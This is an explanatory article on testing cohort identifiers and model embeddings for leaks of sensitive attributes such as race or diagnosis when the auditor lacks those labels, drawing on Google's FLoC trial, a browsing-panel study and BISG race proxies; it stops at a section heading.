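# Testing cohorts and embeddings for leaks of a sensitive attribute the auditor cannot see

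## What a leak is, and what the auditor can see

Companies, hospitals and public bodies often want to let others use personal data without giving them the data itself. A common solution is to share something computed from the data, such as a group number for each person, a list of numbers from a machine learning model, or a summary of many people's records. But the recipient may still be able to use this to work out a fact that nobody meant to reveal, such as a person's race or diagnosis. An auditor could check for this directly by comparing what was shared with the sensitive fact, person by person, but often has no record of that fact.

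Group numbers are the easier case to picture. A cohort is a group of people with similar behaviour who share one identifier. In 2020 Google proposed Federated Learning of Cohorts, or FLoC, to replace third-party cookies, the small files that let advertising companies follow a person from site to site. (Google dropped the proposal in 2022.) The browser would have computed a cohort from the sites its user had recently visited, and websites would have seen only the cohort's name. Google's Privacy Sandbox site gives the example of thousands of people who have recently visited pages about gardening and overseas travel. An advertiser could pick an advertisement for that crowd while each person's history stayed on the device. The public explainer, WICG's *Federated Learning of Cohorts (FLoC)*, uses "43A7" as a sample name, short enough to make plain that it carries little detail. (WICG is a forum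 in which browser makers and others draft new web features.)

An embedding is a list of numbers that a model computes to represent a text, an image, a recording or a person. A chest X-ray might become 768 numbers. Similar inputs get similar lists, so a recipient can train a small classifier on the lists without seeing the originals. Privacy is one reason to share embeddings instead of images. *Erasing the Wrong Thing* (He, Li and colleagues, 2026) points out that they also take less storage and save the recipient computing time. But the model computes the same numbers whatever the recipient's purpose, and nobody can tell by looking at them which facts about the patient they encode.

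The release (R) is whatever the system gives out about a person or group. The custodian holds the raw data and produces the release. The sensitive attribute (S) is the fact that the release should not reveal.

### When a release leaks

A leak is a dependence between R and S that lets someone who sees R guess S better than they could without it. In symbols, there is a leak if Pr(S | R = r) differs from Pr(S) for at least one value r that occurs in the release.

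"Better than before" means better than a guess based on the base rate, the share of the whole population that has the attribute. *t-Closeness* (Li, Li and Venkatasubramanian, 2007) separates what an observer learns from published data into two steps. The observer first learns how common the attribute is in the whole population, and then how common it is in a particular person's group. The paper treats the population figure as public and tries to limit only the second step, a convention that also works for cohorts.

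Suppose that 13% of a population has diabetes, and that 25% of cohort 43A7 does. An observer who knows only the base rate should give a member of that cohort a 13% chance of having diabetes. Seeing the cohort number should raise that to 25%, an increase of 12 percentage points that nearly doubles the probability. The odds, meaning the chance of having the attribute divided by the chance of not having it, rise from 0.13/0.87 ≈ 0.15 to 0.25/0.75 ≈ 0.33, a factor of about 2.2. By Bayes' rule, people with diabetes are therefore about 2.2 times as likely as people without it to be in 43A7.

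The observer's best yes-or-no guess is "no" at both 13% and 25%, so a test that only counted correct guesses would miss the leak. An insurer or advertiser who wanted to reach diabetics would still find the number useful. Rarer attributes can produce much larger shifts. Li and colleagues describe a virus that 1% of people carry and a group in which half do, which raises the odds 99-fold. A downward shift is also a leak. If no one in a cohort has diabetes, the cohort number reveals that, though fewer people would mind.

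Large cohorts can still leak a sensitive attribute. k-anonymity requires at least k people to share each released identifier. This hides which member of the group a person is, but it doesn't hide a trait that most of the group share.

Some specialists would object to calling such a dependence a privacy problem. *Statistical Inference is Not a Privacy Violation* (Bun, Desfontaines, Dwork and colleagues, 2021) considers a 40-year-old smoker. Medical research has established that smoking causes cancer, so anyone who hears that the man smokes can infer that his risk is high. The research found a pattern in the population without violating his privacy, and differential privacy (a mathematical limit on how much one person's data can change the output) deliberately leaves such patterns intact. This seems right about the pattern, since finding out that cohort 43A7 has many diabetics wrongs none of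 its members. But in the example, somebody has already told the observer that the man smokes. In a cohort system, the release itself supplies the personal information, by giving a website a number it did not have before, derived from the visitor's own history. The dependence therefore matters here, though whether it amounts to a wrong depends on what the recipient already knew or was entitled to know.

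W denotes the permitted information in that last condition. In the hospital example that He and colleagues use, recipients may learn from an X-ray embedding whether the patient has a collapsed lung. They should not learn whether the patient has a chest tube, which is evidence of past invasive treatment. Doctors treat collapsed lungs with chest tubes, so the diagnosis alone makes a tube more likely. Guessing from the diagnosis is imputation and doesn't require the embedding. Conditional leakage is what R reveals about S beyond what W already reveals. Testing for it involves comparing patients with the same diagnosis.

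### Why the label is missing

An auditor who had S for every person in the release could test for a leak by counting. Without S, the available tests depend a good deal on where the label is.

Sometimes nobody recorded the sensitive attribute. A browser maker has little reason to ask its users about race, and people may decline to answer. *What Must a Fairness Audit Report When Demographic Data Is Incomplete?* (2025) lists such refusals as a cause of missing data, along with inconsistent records. US law also generally bars lenders from collecting an applicant's race outside mortgage lending, as Xin, Hooker and Huang note in *How Proxy Race Distorts Regression-Based Fairness Audits* (2026). WICG conceded in its explainer that checking cohorts for sensitive categories would require counts that are "difficult or intrusive to obtain".

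In other cases the custodian has S but withholds it. For example, a hospital that shares X-ray embeddings also has the patients' charts, but its duty of confidentiality forbids it from sharing them. The hospital may also withhold S to protect itself, since an outsider who had S could prove that the release leaks it.

A third party may hold S for the same people. US law requires mortgage lenders to record race, so a bank may have a customer's race on file even though the customer's car-loan company is not allowed to ask for it. Census offices, insurers and disease registers also hold sensitive attributes, which they collected for their own purposes, usually under a promise not to share them. The difficulty is combining the labels with the release without either side exposing its records.

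Sometimes the auditor has S only for a different sample. Research panels recruit volunteers who state their race and income, but these volunteers are not the people in the release. In *Privacy Limitations of Interest-based Advertising on The Web*, Berke and Calacci (2022) ran their own implementation of FLoC on the browsing histories of a panel of some 50,000 US households, not on those of the Chrome users in Google's trial. Auditors in this position can measure a leak exactly in the sample, but they then have to argue that the release behaves the same way in its own population.

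Real cases mix these. If half of a site's users answer a question about race, the site has labels only for a self-selected sample, and the users who didn't answer may differ from those who did in the way that matters.

### What the auditor can see

Auditors' access to the system varies as much as their access to the label. Those with the least access have only outputs, such as a file of cohort numbers or embeddings. They can count how many people share each cohort number and, if the file includes account names or postcodes, join it to other records.

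An auditor who can also send queries can choose inputs for which S is already known, such as labelled photographs from a public collection or invented browsing histories that differ in a single respect. Auditors call this black-box access, which *Frontier AI Auditing* (2026) defines as the ability to query a system with inputs and analyse its outputs.

With the code, and the model's weights for an embedding, the auditor can rerun the system on other data and check that a promised safeguard, such as a minimum group size, is in place. The code may not be enough for cohorts. FLoC's last step, for example, sorted everybody's values into groups centrally, so running the same program on other people's data produces similar but not identical cohorts.

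An auditor who has the raw inputs can build stand-ins for S, for example by counting visits to websites about diabetes. *Frontier AI Auditing* groups source code and training data under "outside-the-box" access. For leak tests it is better to treat them separately, because a custodian can publish its code without compromising anyone's privacy, but publishing browsing histories would compromise it.

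These forms of access are not always cumulative. In *Access Denied* (2025), Zaccour, Binns and Rocher consider several set-ups, including one in which the auditor receives individual records without the model's outputs, and so has inputs but no R. They also observe that the organisation under audit mostly sets the terms of access. According to *Towards Auditing AI Systems in the Wild* (2026), outside researchers often have only query access, while internal teams may see everything.

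An attacker may be better equipped than the auditor to find a leak. Research on such attacks usually assumes that the attacker knows S for some people and wants it for the rest. He and colleagues imagine a hospital in a research network that looks up its own patients' charts, learns from them how chest tubes show up in the embeddings, and uses this knowledge on other hospitals' patients. An advertiser whose customers have volunteered a diagnosis could do much the same with cohort numbers. The attacker also has the easier job, because one method that works on some of the people is enough. An auditor who wants to clear a release has to rule out success by any method and any attacker, including attackers with labels that the auditor may not lawfully collect. A poorly equipped auditor's failure to find a leak is therefore weak evidence that a well-equipped attacker would find none.

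### What carries over from fairness audits

Many of the available tests come from fairness auditing. Fairness auditors check whether lenders, insurers and employers treat groups differently, and they have long had to do it without knowing who belongs to which group. One of their standard criteria, demographic parity, requires a system to give favourable decisions at the same rate in every group. Applied to any release R instead of a decision, the criterion requires R to be independent of S. Independence is symmetric, so if people with and without diabetes are spread over the cohorts in the same proportions, every cohort has the same share of diabetics, and a cohort number reveals nothing about diabetes. Zamani, Changizi and colleagues (2025), in *Information-Theoretic Fairness with A Bounded Statistical Parity Constraint*, point out that this condition is called perfect privacy in the privacy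 literature and perfect demographic parity in the fairness literature.

When independence fails, each kind of measurement can still be converted into the other. Suppose a lender approves 50% of men and 40% of women. An observer who sees only the decisions, and guesses "man" for every approval and "woman" for every refusal, is right about 50% of the men and 60% of the women. The average of the two, called the balanced accuracy, is 55%, compared with 50% for blind guessing. *On the Alignment of Group Fairness with Attribute Privacy* (Aalmoes, Duddu and Boutet, 2022) proves that, in general, the best balanced accuracy from a yes-or-no output is ½(1 + gap), where the gap is the difference between the two approval rates. *Certifying and removing disparate impact* (2014) had already linked a legal test for discrimination to how well one can predict the protected group.

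Averages of this kind can hide a lot when a release has thousands of possible values. Suppose cohort 43A7 holds 1% of the population, including about 1.9% of all diabetics and 0.9% of everyone else, a gap of one percentage point. An observer who guesses "diabetic" for its members and "not diabetic" for all others has a balanced accuracy of 50.5%, barely better than chance. Yet the odds that a member of the cohort is diabetic are more than double the odds for the population as a whole.

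The two aims differ when fairness auditors use other criteria. Equalized odds requires equal approval rates among people with the same true outcome, such as those who would repay. If 60% of one group would repay and 40% of another, a lender with perfect foresight satisfies equalized odds by approving 60% and 40%, but an observer can use its decisions to guess the group with a balanced accuracy of 60%. A lender can also be unfair without leaking, by approving the same share of each group but choosing carelessly in one of them. Unlike a lending decision, being placed in cohort 43A7 rather than another makes no one better off until somebody acts on it, so a leak test has to check for any dependence, in either direction, regardless of who is harmed.

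The remedies also conflict. Fairness auditors generally want organisations to record S so that they can measure disparities, while anyone worried about leaks wants fewer copies of it.

### Notation and the two errors

P is a proxy, meaning an observed stand-in for S, and Y is an outcome recorded elsewhere.

| Symbol | Meaning | Cohort example | X-ray example |
|---|---|---|---|
| R | The release | Cohort 43A7 | The 768 numbers |
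| S | The sensitive attribute | Diabetes | A chest tube |
| P | A proxy for S | Visits to diabetes websites | A long hospital stay |
| Y | An outcome recorded elsewhere | Purchases at an online pharmacy | A later readmission |
| W | Permitted information | The page the user is reading | A collapsed lung |

A test gives a false alarm if it reports a leak when R and S are independent, and a false clearance if it reports no leak when there is one.

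Small samples can produce false alarms by chance. If 13% of a cohort has diabetes and the auditor has labels for 20 of its members, there is about an 11% chance that five or more of the 20 (at least 25%) will be diabetic. Testing thousands of such cohorts would produce hundreds of false alarms. Proxies also cause false alarms, which larger samples do not prevent. For example, a cohort full of nursing students may visit diabetes websites constantly but have no more diabetes than anyone else.

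False clearances come from proxies so inaccurate that they blur a real difference, classifiers too simple to find the pattern, and averages like the 50.5% above. They are usually worse than false alarms, because the custodian can later reverse a decision to withhold or degrade a useful release but cannot recall data once recipients have copies.

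## Testing cohorts for over-represented groups: Google's FLoC

Google tested FLoC's cohorts for sensitive attributes, and so did Berke and Calacci, but neither test had all the data it needed. Google had its users' browsing histories but no record of their race or health, so it counted visits to sensitive websites. Berke and Calacci had people's race and income, but for a research panel rather than the users in Google's trial. Both tests compared a group's share of each cohort with its share of the whole population, which is the simplest way to look for a leak.

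### How FLoC assigned a cohort

Google began the trial on 30 March 2021 in ten countries, including the United States, India and Brazil, according to Digiday's *‘We can’t un-FLoC ourselves’*. (Digiday is a trade publication about advertising and media.) The algorithm is public, and The Chromium Projects' *FLoC Origin Trial & Clustering* describes each step. (Chromium is the open-source project behind Chrome.)

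The browser began with the domains, such as example.com, that its user had visited in the past seven days, ignoring which pages the user had read there. A domain counted only if one of its pages loaded advertising or called FLoC. Users with fewer than seven domains got no cohort.

Next, the browser used a fixed formula to convert each domain name into 50 random-looking numbers, so every browser had the same numbers for the same domain. The browser added up the lists position by position and kept only the sign of each total. Suppose a user had visited three sites (too few for a real cohort) whose first numbers were 0.8, −0.3 and −1.1. These add up to −0.6, so the first bit of the user's code would be 0. A positive total would have made it 1. Engineers call this method SimHash.

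People who visit many of the same sites tend to get the same bits. If two people have each visited n domains and share m of them, they agree on any one bit with probability 1 − arccos(m/n)/π. For two people with 20 domains each, this is 50% if they share none, 67% if they share 10 and 86% if they share 18. A site's numbers don't depend on its subject, so people who read about diabetes on different sites are no more likely to get the same bits than any two strangers.

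Google's server then sorted the codes into cohorts. It split users in two by the first bit of their code, split each part by the second bit, and kept splitting as long as both new parts had at least 2,000 users. It counted only people who synced their browsing history with Google and met some other conditions, so the real cohorts were larger. This produced 33,872 cohorts, each defined by the first 13 to 20 bits of the code. Google sent the list to every copy of Chrome, so each copy could look up its own user's cohort.

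### Google's test for sensitive cohorts

Google got around the missing labels by using behaviour as a proxy. It took websites in sensitive categories, such as medical, religious, political and adult sites, and measured how often each cohort's members visited them. As Berke and Calacci describe the method, Google blocked a cohort C if, for any sensitive category X,

CohortFreq(X, C) − PopulationFreq(X) > t.

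The first term is the share of the cohort's members who visited a site in that category, and the second is the share of all users who did. Google called this t-closeness, after a rule Li and colleagues proposed for published tables. Their rule compares the whole distribution of an attribute in a group with its distribution in the full table, and requires the distance between them to be at most t. Google's version checks one category at a time and only for over-representation, so a cohort whose members all avoided religious sites would pass for that category.

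Google set t at 0.1, or ten percentage points, after using synced browsing histories to estimate how many cohorts various thresholds would block, since a stricter threshold would leave advertisers with fewer cohorts to use. In the trial, the test blocked 792 of the 33,872 cohorts, or 2.3%. A website that requested a visitor's cohort got the same error whether the cohort was blocked, the visitor was browsing privately, or the visitor had been to too few sites. A distinctive error would have revealed that the visitor belonged to a sensitive cohort. In *Intent to Experiment*, Xiao (2021) told developers that the Chrome team would keep monitoring the cohorts and block some if necessary.

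In the notation of the previous section, Google tested the dependence between R and P, where P is a visit to a sensitive site. For some attributes, P is close to what needs protecting, since a person who reads about a rare disease may want to keep that private whether or not they have it. Race is different because no website visit records it. Google's advertising rules list race as a sensitive category, but Google never compared the racial make-up of its cohorts with that of its users.

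The cohort and the proxy also come from the same browsing history, which makes the proxy's errors hard to predict. The nursing students in the earlier example would tend to share cohorts because they visit the same nursing-school sites, so the proxy is wrong more often in some cohorts than in others. These uneven errors can create or cancel differences between cohorts, whereas errors that were equally common in every cohort would only blur them.

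According to WICG, Google logged cohorts only for users who had signed in, synced their history, allowed third-party cookies and switched on personalised advertising. Someone who had turned off personalised advertising because they were researching an illness could still have a cohort number, but their visits did not count towards that cohort's score. If such people are concentrated in particular cohorts, Google's figures for those cohorts are too low.

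### A fixed threshold is lenient towards rare categories

Suppose 1% of users visit websites about addiction treatment. A cohort in which 10.9% of members do so passes Google's test because it is 9.9 percentage points above the population, even though its members' odds of visiting such sites are about 12 times those of users in general. For a category that 40% of users visit, the test blocks a cohort in which 50.1% do, although the odds there are only 1.5 times those of users in general.

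In principle, every visitor to the addiction sites could belong to just 9% of the cohorts, making up 10.9% of the members of each. Google would still have blocked none of the cohorts for this category.

Li and colleagues had pointed out the problem in 2007. Their distance measure gives a rise from 1% to 11% and a rise from 40% to 50% the same score, 0.1, though they conceded that the first is arguably much more significant. *Publishing Microdata with a Robust Privacy Guarantee* (Cao and Karras, 2012) proposed a relative threshold instead, called β-likeness. It requires that (q − p)/p ≤ β, where p is an attribute's share of the population and q is its share of a group. With β = 1, no attribute can be more than twice as common in a group as in the population.

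| Share of all users | Highest share that passes at t = 0.1 | Rise in odds | Highest share that passes at β = 1 | Rise in odds |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 11% | 12.2 times | 2% | 2.0 times |
| 5% | 15% | 3.4 times | 10% | 2.1 times |
| 13% | 23% | 2.0 times | 26% | 2.4 times |
| 40% | 50% | 1.5 times | 80% | 6.0 times |

The relative threshold is much stricter for rare attributes than for common ones. At β = 1, a group in which everyone has an attribute would still pass if more than half of the population has it. Cao and Karras noticed this and added a stricter version that also protects common attributes. An auditor could also cap the rise in odds, which would treat rare and common attributes alike.

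Google's cohorts were large enough for a stricter rule on rare categories. If 1% of users visit a category and are spread at random, only about one of 33,872 cohorts of 2,000 people would have more than 2% visitors. Almost every cohort that failed a 2% limit would therefore have failed for some reason other than chance. The stricter rule would also have removed useful cohorts, and only Google had the data to work out how many.

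### The list of categories decides what the test can find

Google took its sensitive categories from its own advertising policy. Digiday lists race or ethnicity, religious belief, political affiliation, sexual interest and personal hardships such as illness or a criminal record. WICG acknowledged in the explainer that there is "no globally accepted notion of sensitive categories". W3C TAG, a review group for the consortium that sets web standards, asked in its *Early design review for the FLoC API* (2021) who would choose the categories. It wanted a diverse group to choose them, and a lasting public record that did not belong to a single company.

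Mozilla's *Privacy analysis of FLoC* raises the further problem that ordinary websites can be correlated with sensitive ones. (Mozilla makes Firefox, a competitor of Chrome.) Suppose that 13% of users are Black but 40% of one cohort's members are, because the members like the same music and local news sites. None of those sites is on the sensitive list. If the members visit medical, religious and political sites at the usual rates, Google's formula gives zero for every category and the cohort passes.

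Bennett Cyphers, a technologist at the digital-rights group Electronic Frontier Foundation (EFF), thought such cases highly likely. Digiday quotes his argument that demographic groups visit different parts of the web in ways that a list of sensitive sites does not capture. He added that tracking companies could find the pattern anyway, since they already hold demographic data on millions of people and could look up their cohorts.

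A cohort can also pass on average while revealing a lot about some of its members. Mozilla gives the example of a cohort whose French-speaking members visit a type of sensitive site more than usual while its English-speaking members do not. Suppose that 5% of users in each language visit such sites. In one cohort, 90% of members speak English and 5% of them visit, while the other 10% speak French and half of them visit. The cohort's overall rate is 9.5%, which is 4.5 points above normal, so it passes. But websites can see which language a browser uses, so a site that saw this cohort number and a French browser could infer a 50% chance that the user visits the sensitive sites.

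Broad categories cause a similar problem. If 30% of users visit a medical site in a given week and 35% of a cohort's members do, the cohort passes, even if most of its medical visits are to a site about a single rare disease. Splitting the category by disease would reveal this, but the ten-point threshold would then be too lenient for most diseases.

### Testing with a panel that stated its race and income

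Berke and Calacci kept Google's formula but replaced website visits with people's own statements about their households. Their data came from comScore, a company that measures internet audiences. comScore recruited households online with cash prizes and free software, and had them install a program that recorded the domains they visited. Each household reported its income and its race, choosing from "Black", "White", "Asian" and "Other". The records covered 93,808 computers over the 52 weeks of 2017.

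The researchers treated each computer's week of browsing as one record and, like Google, dropped records with fewer than seven domains. This removed more than half of the records and left about 2.07 million.

The researchers first checked whether racial and income groups browsed differently, because if they did not, no method of grouping people by browsing could sort them by race. They compared each group's visits to the 10 most popular domains with everyone's, then did the same for the top 20, and so on up to 100. Every racial and income group differed significantly from the whole in every comparison, while a randomly chosen control group never did. With so many records, even tiny differences would be statistically significant, but some of these were larger. The 21st most popular site received 0.37% of Black households' visits and 0.15% of white households' visits. Another site received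 0.38% of visits from households with incomes of at least $150,000 and 0.13% of visits from those below $25,000.

The researchers then drew ten samples from each week, 520 in all, and matched each one to census figures for the joint distribution of race and income. The samples averaged 21,875 computers. Google's minimum of 2,000 users per cohort would have produced only a few cohorts per sample, so the researchers lowered it to 30. This gave a ratio of cohorts to minimum cohort size similar to that in Google's trial, which was about 17 to 1. Cohorts were typically about one and a half times the minimum size, or about 45 members here.

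For every cohort in every sample, the researchers calculated how far each racial or income group's share exceeded its share of the sample. They then counted the cohorts that exceeded various thresholds, including Google's 0.1. Because some cohorts this small would exceed a threshold by chance, they estimated how many would do so in two ways. First, they shuffled the SimHash codes among the members of a sample, which kept the cohort structure but broke any connection with race or income. Second, they calculated the expected count from the binomial distribution, treating each cohort member as a random draw whose chance of belonging to the group equaled the group's population share. The two methods gave almost identical baselines.

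For both race and income, the real cohorts exceeded the thresholds about as often as they would by chance, whether the minimum cohort size was 25, 35 or 2,000. The researchers also simulated a population the size they estimated for Google's trial, about 102 million devices in 33,872 cohorts, and assigned race and income at random. No simulated cohort exceeded 0.1. They concluded that, if their samples were representative, Google's real cohorts might not have exceeded 0.1 either.

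### Three explanations

Berke and Calacci found this surprising, since the groups did browse differently. They offered three possible explanations. The differences may have been too small to affect the cohorts. FLoC may have grouped people effectively, but by interests unrelated to race or income. Or it may not have grouped people effectively at all.

The algorithm itself gives some support to the third. If a user with 20 domains replaces one of them, each bit of the code has about a 10% chance of changing, by the formula above. A typical cohort in Google's trial depended on about 15 bits, so there was about an 80% chance that at least one would change and move the user to a different cohort. Cohorts that change this easily probably could not have tracked anything as stable as race very closely, though they could still have tracked it a little.

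Two further tests on the same data could help decide between the explanations. Researchers could train a classifier to predict race from the full list of domains. If it did badly, the first explanation would look right. They could also check how many more domains two users in the same cohort share than two random users do. A very small difference would favour the third explanation.

Which explanation is right matters for other systems. If browsing reveals little about race, any cohorts built from it should leak little about race. If FLoC was just bad at grouping people, a better algorithm would be more useful to advertisers and would probably leak more. Berke and Calacci make the same point, and note that Google regarded the trial version as preliminary.

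### How large a leak could the test have missed?

A null result is informative only if the test would probably have detected a leak large enough to matter. That depends first on cohort size. If 13% of the population is Black, the Black share of a random group of 30 people will typically differ from 13% by about 6 percentage points (the standard error, √(0.13 × 0.87/30)). The standard error is about 5 points for a group of 45 and about 0.75 points for a group of 2,000.

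At Google's scale, a cohort that was 23% Black would be 13 standard errors above the population share, too far to be explained by chance. In a cohort of 45, the share would exceed 23% by chance about 2.7% of the time, so a real leak would have to make such cohorts more common than that to be detected.

Suppose FLoC sorted people by race, but only slightly, so that the true share of Black members was between 9% and 17% in most cohorts (a standard deviation of 2 points). In a sample of 486 cohorts of 45 people, about 13 cohorts would be above the 23% threshold by luck alone, and about 18 with this leak. But the number would vary by about 3.6 from one sample to the next, so an auditor could easily miss the difference in a single sample.

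Averaging 520 independent samples would give a count precise enough to separate 13 from 18 easily, but these samples were far from independent. About 40,000 computers qualified in a typical week and each sample used nearly 22,000 of them, so two samples from the same week would share more than half of their members. Many of the same computers also appeared week after week.

Berke and Calacci report that the luck-only figures fell almost entirely within the 95% confidence intervals for the real cohorts. It is unclear from their description whether the intervals show the spread between samples or the uncertainty in the average. A leak of this size should have been visible if they show the uncertainty in the average, because the intervals would then be narrow, but it could have fitted inside them if they show the spread.

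Extreme cohorts would have been much easier to find. A random group of 45 people from a population that is 13% Black will almost never be half Black, so even a few such cohorts per sample should have stood out at the higher thresholds. The test therefore gives good evidence against strong racial clustering in a few cohorts, but weaker evidence against a slight racial skew in many.

Counting the cohorts above a threshold also discards information, because a cohort at 22% counts the same as one at 5%. An auditor can instead take the squared difference between each cohort's share and 13%, multiply it by the number of members, divide by 0.13 × 0.87, and add up the results. If race and cohort are independent, the total should be close to the number of cohorts, here 486, with a standard deviation of 31. The slight leak above would add about 77, or 2.5 standard deviations, compared with only 1.4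 in the threshold count. The total is therefore the better test of whether there is any leak at all, though it doesn't show which cohorts are responsible.

### Did the samples resemble Google's trial?

A second problem is that the samples' cohorts were coarser than Google's, which more sensitive statistics would not fix. Dividing 22,000 people into groups of 45 uses about nine bits of the SimHash code, while Google's cohorts used 13 to 20. Two people who share half of their domains are about 13 times as likely as two strangers to match on nine bits, but about 75 times as likely to match on 15. Google's cohorts should therefore have contained people with more similar browsing, and could have been more similar in race too. Raising the minimum size to 2,000, as the researchers did in one check, makes the problem worse because it leaves only a few very broad cohorts. A sample of this size cannot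 match both the trial's cohort sizes and its fine divisions at once.

One way round this would be to use Google's own list of cohorts, which was stored in every copy of Chrome. Berke and Calacci considered this but decided against it, because their users would have been spread too thinly over 33,872 cohorts to calculate a share for each one. An auditor could still pool the cohorts, for example by checking whether pairs of panel members in the same cohort are the same race more often than random pairs. Even if the 40,000 computers in a typical week were spread evenly, they would form more than 23,000 such pairs. By a rough calculation, this would be enough to detect a standard deviation across cohorts of about 4 percentage points in the share of Black members, and combining weeks would improve on that.

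Such a test would need to account for households with several computers. The panel had nearly two per household, and the data did not show which computers shared a home. Two computers in the same home have the same stated race and probably visit some of the same sites, which would look like a leak. Dropping pairs with the same postcode would remove most of these same-home pairs. Shared homes would also have pushed the researchers' own test towards finding a leak, so finding none slightly strengthens their result.

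Other features of the panel could have hidden a leak. The labels describe households, so they are wrong for some of the individuals using the computers, and such errors usually make groups look more alike than they are. People who let a company track them in return for prizes may also share unusual habits. Matching the samples to the census corrects each group's proportion but not how its members browse. Berke and Calacci thought the browsing differences they had found made this less of a worry, but they did not consider the matter settled.

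The data also came from 2017, four years before the trial, and only from the United States. Different sites become popular over four years, and racial categories and browsing habits are different in India or Brazil.

Finally, the researchers had to rebuild the algorithm. They used open-source SimHash code that Google's engineers had checked, but wrote the sorting step themselves. Their inputs also differed from Google's, which included only domains that carried advertising or used FLoC. The researchers describe no such filter, and their list of the 100 most visited domains includes wikipedia.org, which carries no advertising and so would normally not have counted in the trial. Nobody knows whether the filter made cohorts more or less revealing, because visits to sites without advertising might have helped distinguish groups or might have diluted the differences visible from other sites.

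The study is reasonable evidence that FLoC's method did not produce strikingly segregated cohorts in the United States, but it is not strong evidence that the 33,872 real cohorts were independent of race and income. It also tested only those two attributes. To find out whether cohorts leak diabetes or sexual orientation, a panel's organisers would have to ask its members about those as well.

### Google withdraws FLoC

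In August 2021, Josh Karlin of the Chrome team told the W3C TAG reviewers that feedback from them and others had convinced the team to work on the design again. On 25 January 2022, Goel (2022) announced Topics as FLoC's replacement in *Get to know the new Topics API for Privacy Sandbox*. With Topics, the browser shares a few interests from a list that excludes sensitive subjects such as race.

Google gave little explanation for dropping FLoC beyond citing community feedback and what it had learned from the trial. The demographic question may have played only a small part, because FLoC had another serious weakness. A user's sequence of cohorts over several weeks was often unique, so it could be used to track them. Google published the number of cohorts and the number it had blocked, but no figures on members' race or income.

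## Inferring the missing attribute from names and addresses

Google had no record of its users' race, but an online shop might have been able to estimate its customers' race from their names and delivery addresses. In the United States, many surnames are much more common in one racial group than in others, and many neighbourhoods are still segregated. During the trial, the shop could also have read customers' cohort numbers when they visited its site.

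The standard way to combine surnames and addresses is Bayesian Improved Surname Geocoding (BISG), which Elliott and colleagues developed for research on health disparities. The US Consumer Financial Protection Bureau's *Using publicly available information to proxy for unidentified race and ethnicity* (2014) explains how the regulator uses BISG to check lenders that are not allowed to ask applicants their race. Researchers and Meta have also used it to study who sees which advertisements. BISG estimates only race and ethnicity, but its errors affect a leak test in the same way as those of any other proxy, such as visits to diabetes websites.

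### How BISG works

BISG starts with the racial breakdown of a surname, which the Census Bureau publishes, and adjusts it for where the person lives:

Pr(race | surname, area) = Pr(race | surname) × Pr(area | race) ÷ (the sum of the same product over all races)

The first term is the share of people with that surname who are of a given race. The second is the share of all people of that race who live in the area.

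Suppose that half of the people with a certain surname are Black, and that a country of 200 million adults is 13% Black. One of them lives in a district of 4,000 adults, of whom 10% are Black. The district then contains 400 of the country's 26 million Black adults, or 15.4 per million, and 3,600 of the 174 million others, or 20.7 per million. Multiplying each by one half gives 7.7 and 10.3, so the probability that this person is Black is 7.7/(7.7 + 10.3), or 43%. In a district of the same size that is 60% Black, the same surname gives 91%. (Real versions distinguish five or six groups, but the arithmetic is the same.)

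Multiplying the terms is correct only if surname and area are independent among people of the same race. Xin and colleagues point out that relatives often share a surname and live near each other. The assumption can also fail because racial categories are broad. In *Estimating Racial Disparities When Race is Not Observed* (2024), McCartan, Fisher and colleagues give the example of Asian Americans named Gupta, who are more likely than other Asian Americans to live in the eastern United States. Greengard and Gelman have proposed replacing the assumption with counts of surnames by place from state voter files, according to *Principled Frequentist Estimation of Racial Disparity in Credit Approval under Unobserved Race* (2025).

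A variant called BIFSG adds first name as a third term and assumes that all three pieces of information are independent within each race. First names can improve the guess, but McCartan and colleagues note that first-name data do not come from the census, and that parents' choice of name is related to their social class.

### How a proxy shrinks a leak

Suppose the auditor turns the BISG probabilities into yes-or-no labels and counts them in each cohort. Let a be the true positive rate, the share of people with the attribute whom the proxy labels correctly, and b the false positive rate, the share of people without it whom the proxy labels as having it. The simplest case is non-differential error, in which both rates are the same in every cohort.

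If a share q of the cohort has the attribute, the proxy labels a share aq + b(1 − q) of its members. In the whole population, where the share is p, it labels ap + b(1 − p). Subtracting one from the other gives

proxy excess = (a − b) × (q − p).

The excess measured with a proxy equals the true excess multiplied by the difference between the proxy's true positive rate and its false positive rate. In cohort 43A7, 25% of members have diabetes, compared with 13% of the population, so the true excess is 12 points. A proxy with rates of 0.80 and 0.05 labels 23.75% of the cohort and 14.75% of the population as diabetic. The measured excess is therefore 9 points, and the cohort passes because this is below Google's ten-point threshold.

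An auditor who knows the two rates can correct for this by dividing the proxy excess by a − b, here 9/0.75 = 12. Lowering the threshold from 10 points to 7.5 has the same effect. But the correction also magnifies chance variation. In a typical cohort of 2,000, the standard error of the corrected share is about 1.1 points, compared with 0.75 for a direct count, so the auditor needs about twice as many people for the same precision.

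### Errors that vary between cohorts

Error is differential when the rates themselves depend on the cohort. If they are a′ and b′ in one cohort and a and b overall, then

proxy excess = (a − b)(q − p) + q(a′ − a) + (1 − q)(b′ − b).

The last two terms come from the uneven errors, and they can be large even when the true excess is zero. Suppose 13% of a cohort has diabetes, the same as the population share, but the proxy's false positive rate in the cohort is 17% instead of 5%, perhaps because many of its members are nursing students. The proxy excess is then 10.4 points, and the auditor reports a leak that does not exist. Conversely, if 25% of a cohort has diabetes but the proxy recognises only 44% of them, the proxy excess is zero and the auditor misses a real leak. False positives matter more for uncommon attributes, because most of the cohort lacks the attribute and could be wrongly flagged.

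BISG's errors are likely to be differential in any system that picks up where people live. In the example above, someone with the surname had a 43% chance of being Black in one district and a 91% chance in the other. If the auditor labels each person as Black or not Black, whichever is more probable, the false positive rate for that surname is 0% in the first district and 100% in the second. The sites FLoC used could include local newspapers, so BISG could make a cohort of white readers in a mostly Black city look much more Black than it was.

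An accurate proxy can still miss a leak completely. *Geometry of Relaxed Fair Regression* (Generali Lince, Flamary and colleagues, 2026) constructs a system whose output is independent of the best available guess at a person's group, but not of the group itself. The output is a number between 0.3 and 0.8, and cutting that range in half gives two cohorts. With 1,000 people in the group and 1,000 outside it, the counts are as follows.

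| | Cohort A | Cohort B |
|---|---|---|
| In the group, and the proxy is right | 400 | 400 |
| In the group, but the proxy is wrong | 0 | 200 |
| Not in the group, and the proxy is right | 600 | 400 |
| Share in the group according to the proxy | 40% | 40% |
| True share in the group | 40% | 60% |

The proxy is right about 90% of the people and shows no difference between the cohorts. Yet knowing a person's cohort changes the probability that they belong to the group from 50% to either 60% or 40%. The proxy's mistakes are all in cohort B and exactly cancel the real difference. Generali Lince and colleagues use the example to show that a system can be fair with respect to a proxy without being fair with respect to the real groups.

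### When a positive result proves a leak

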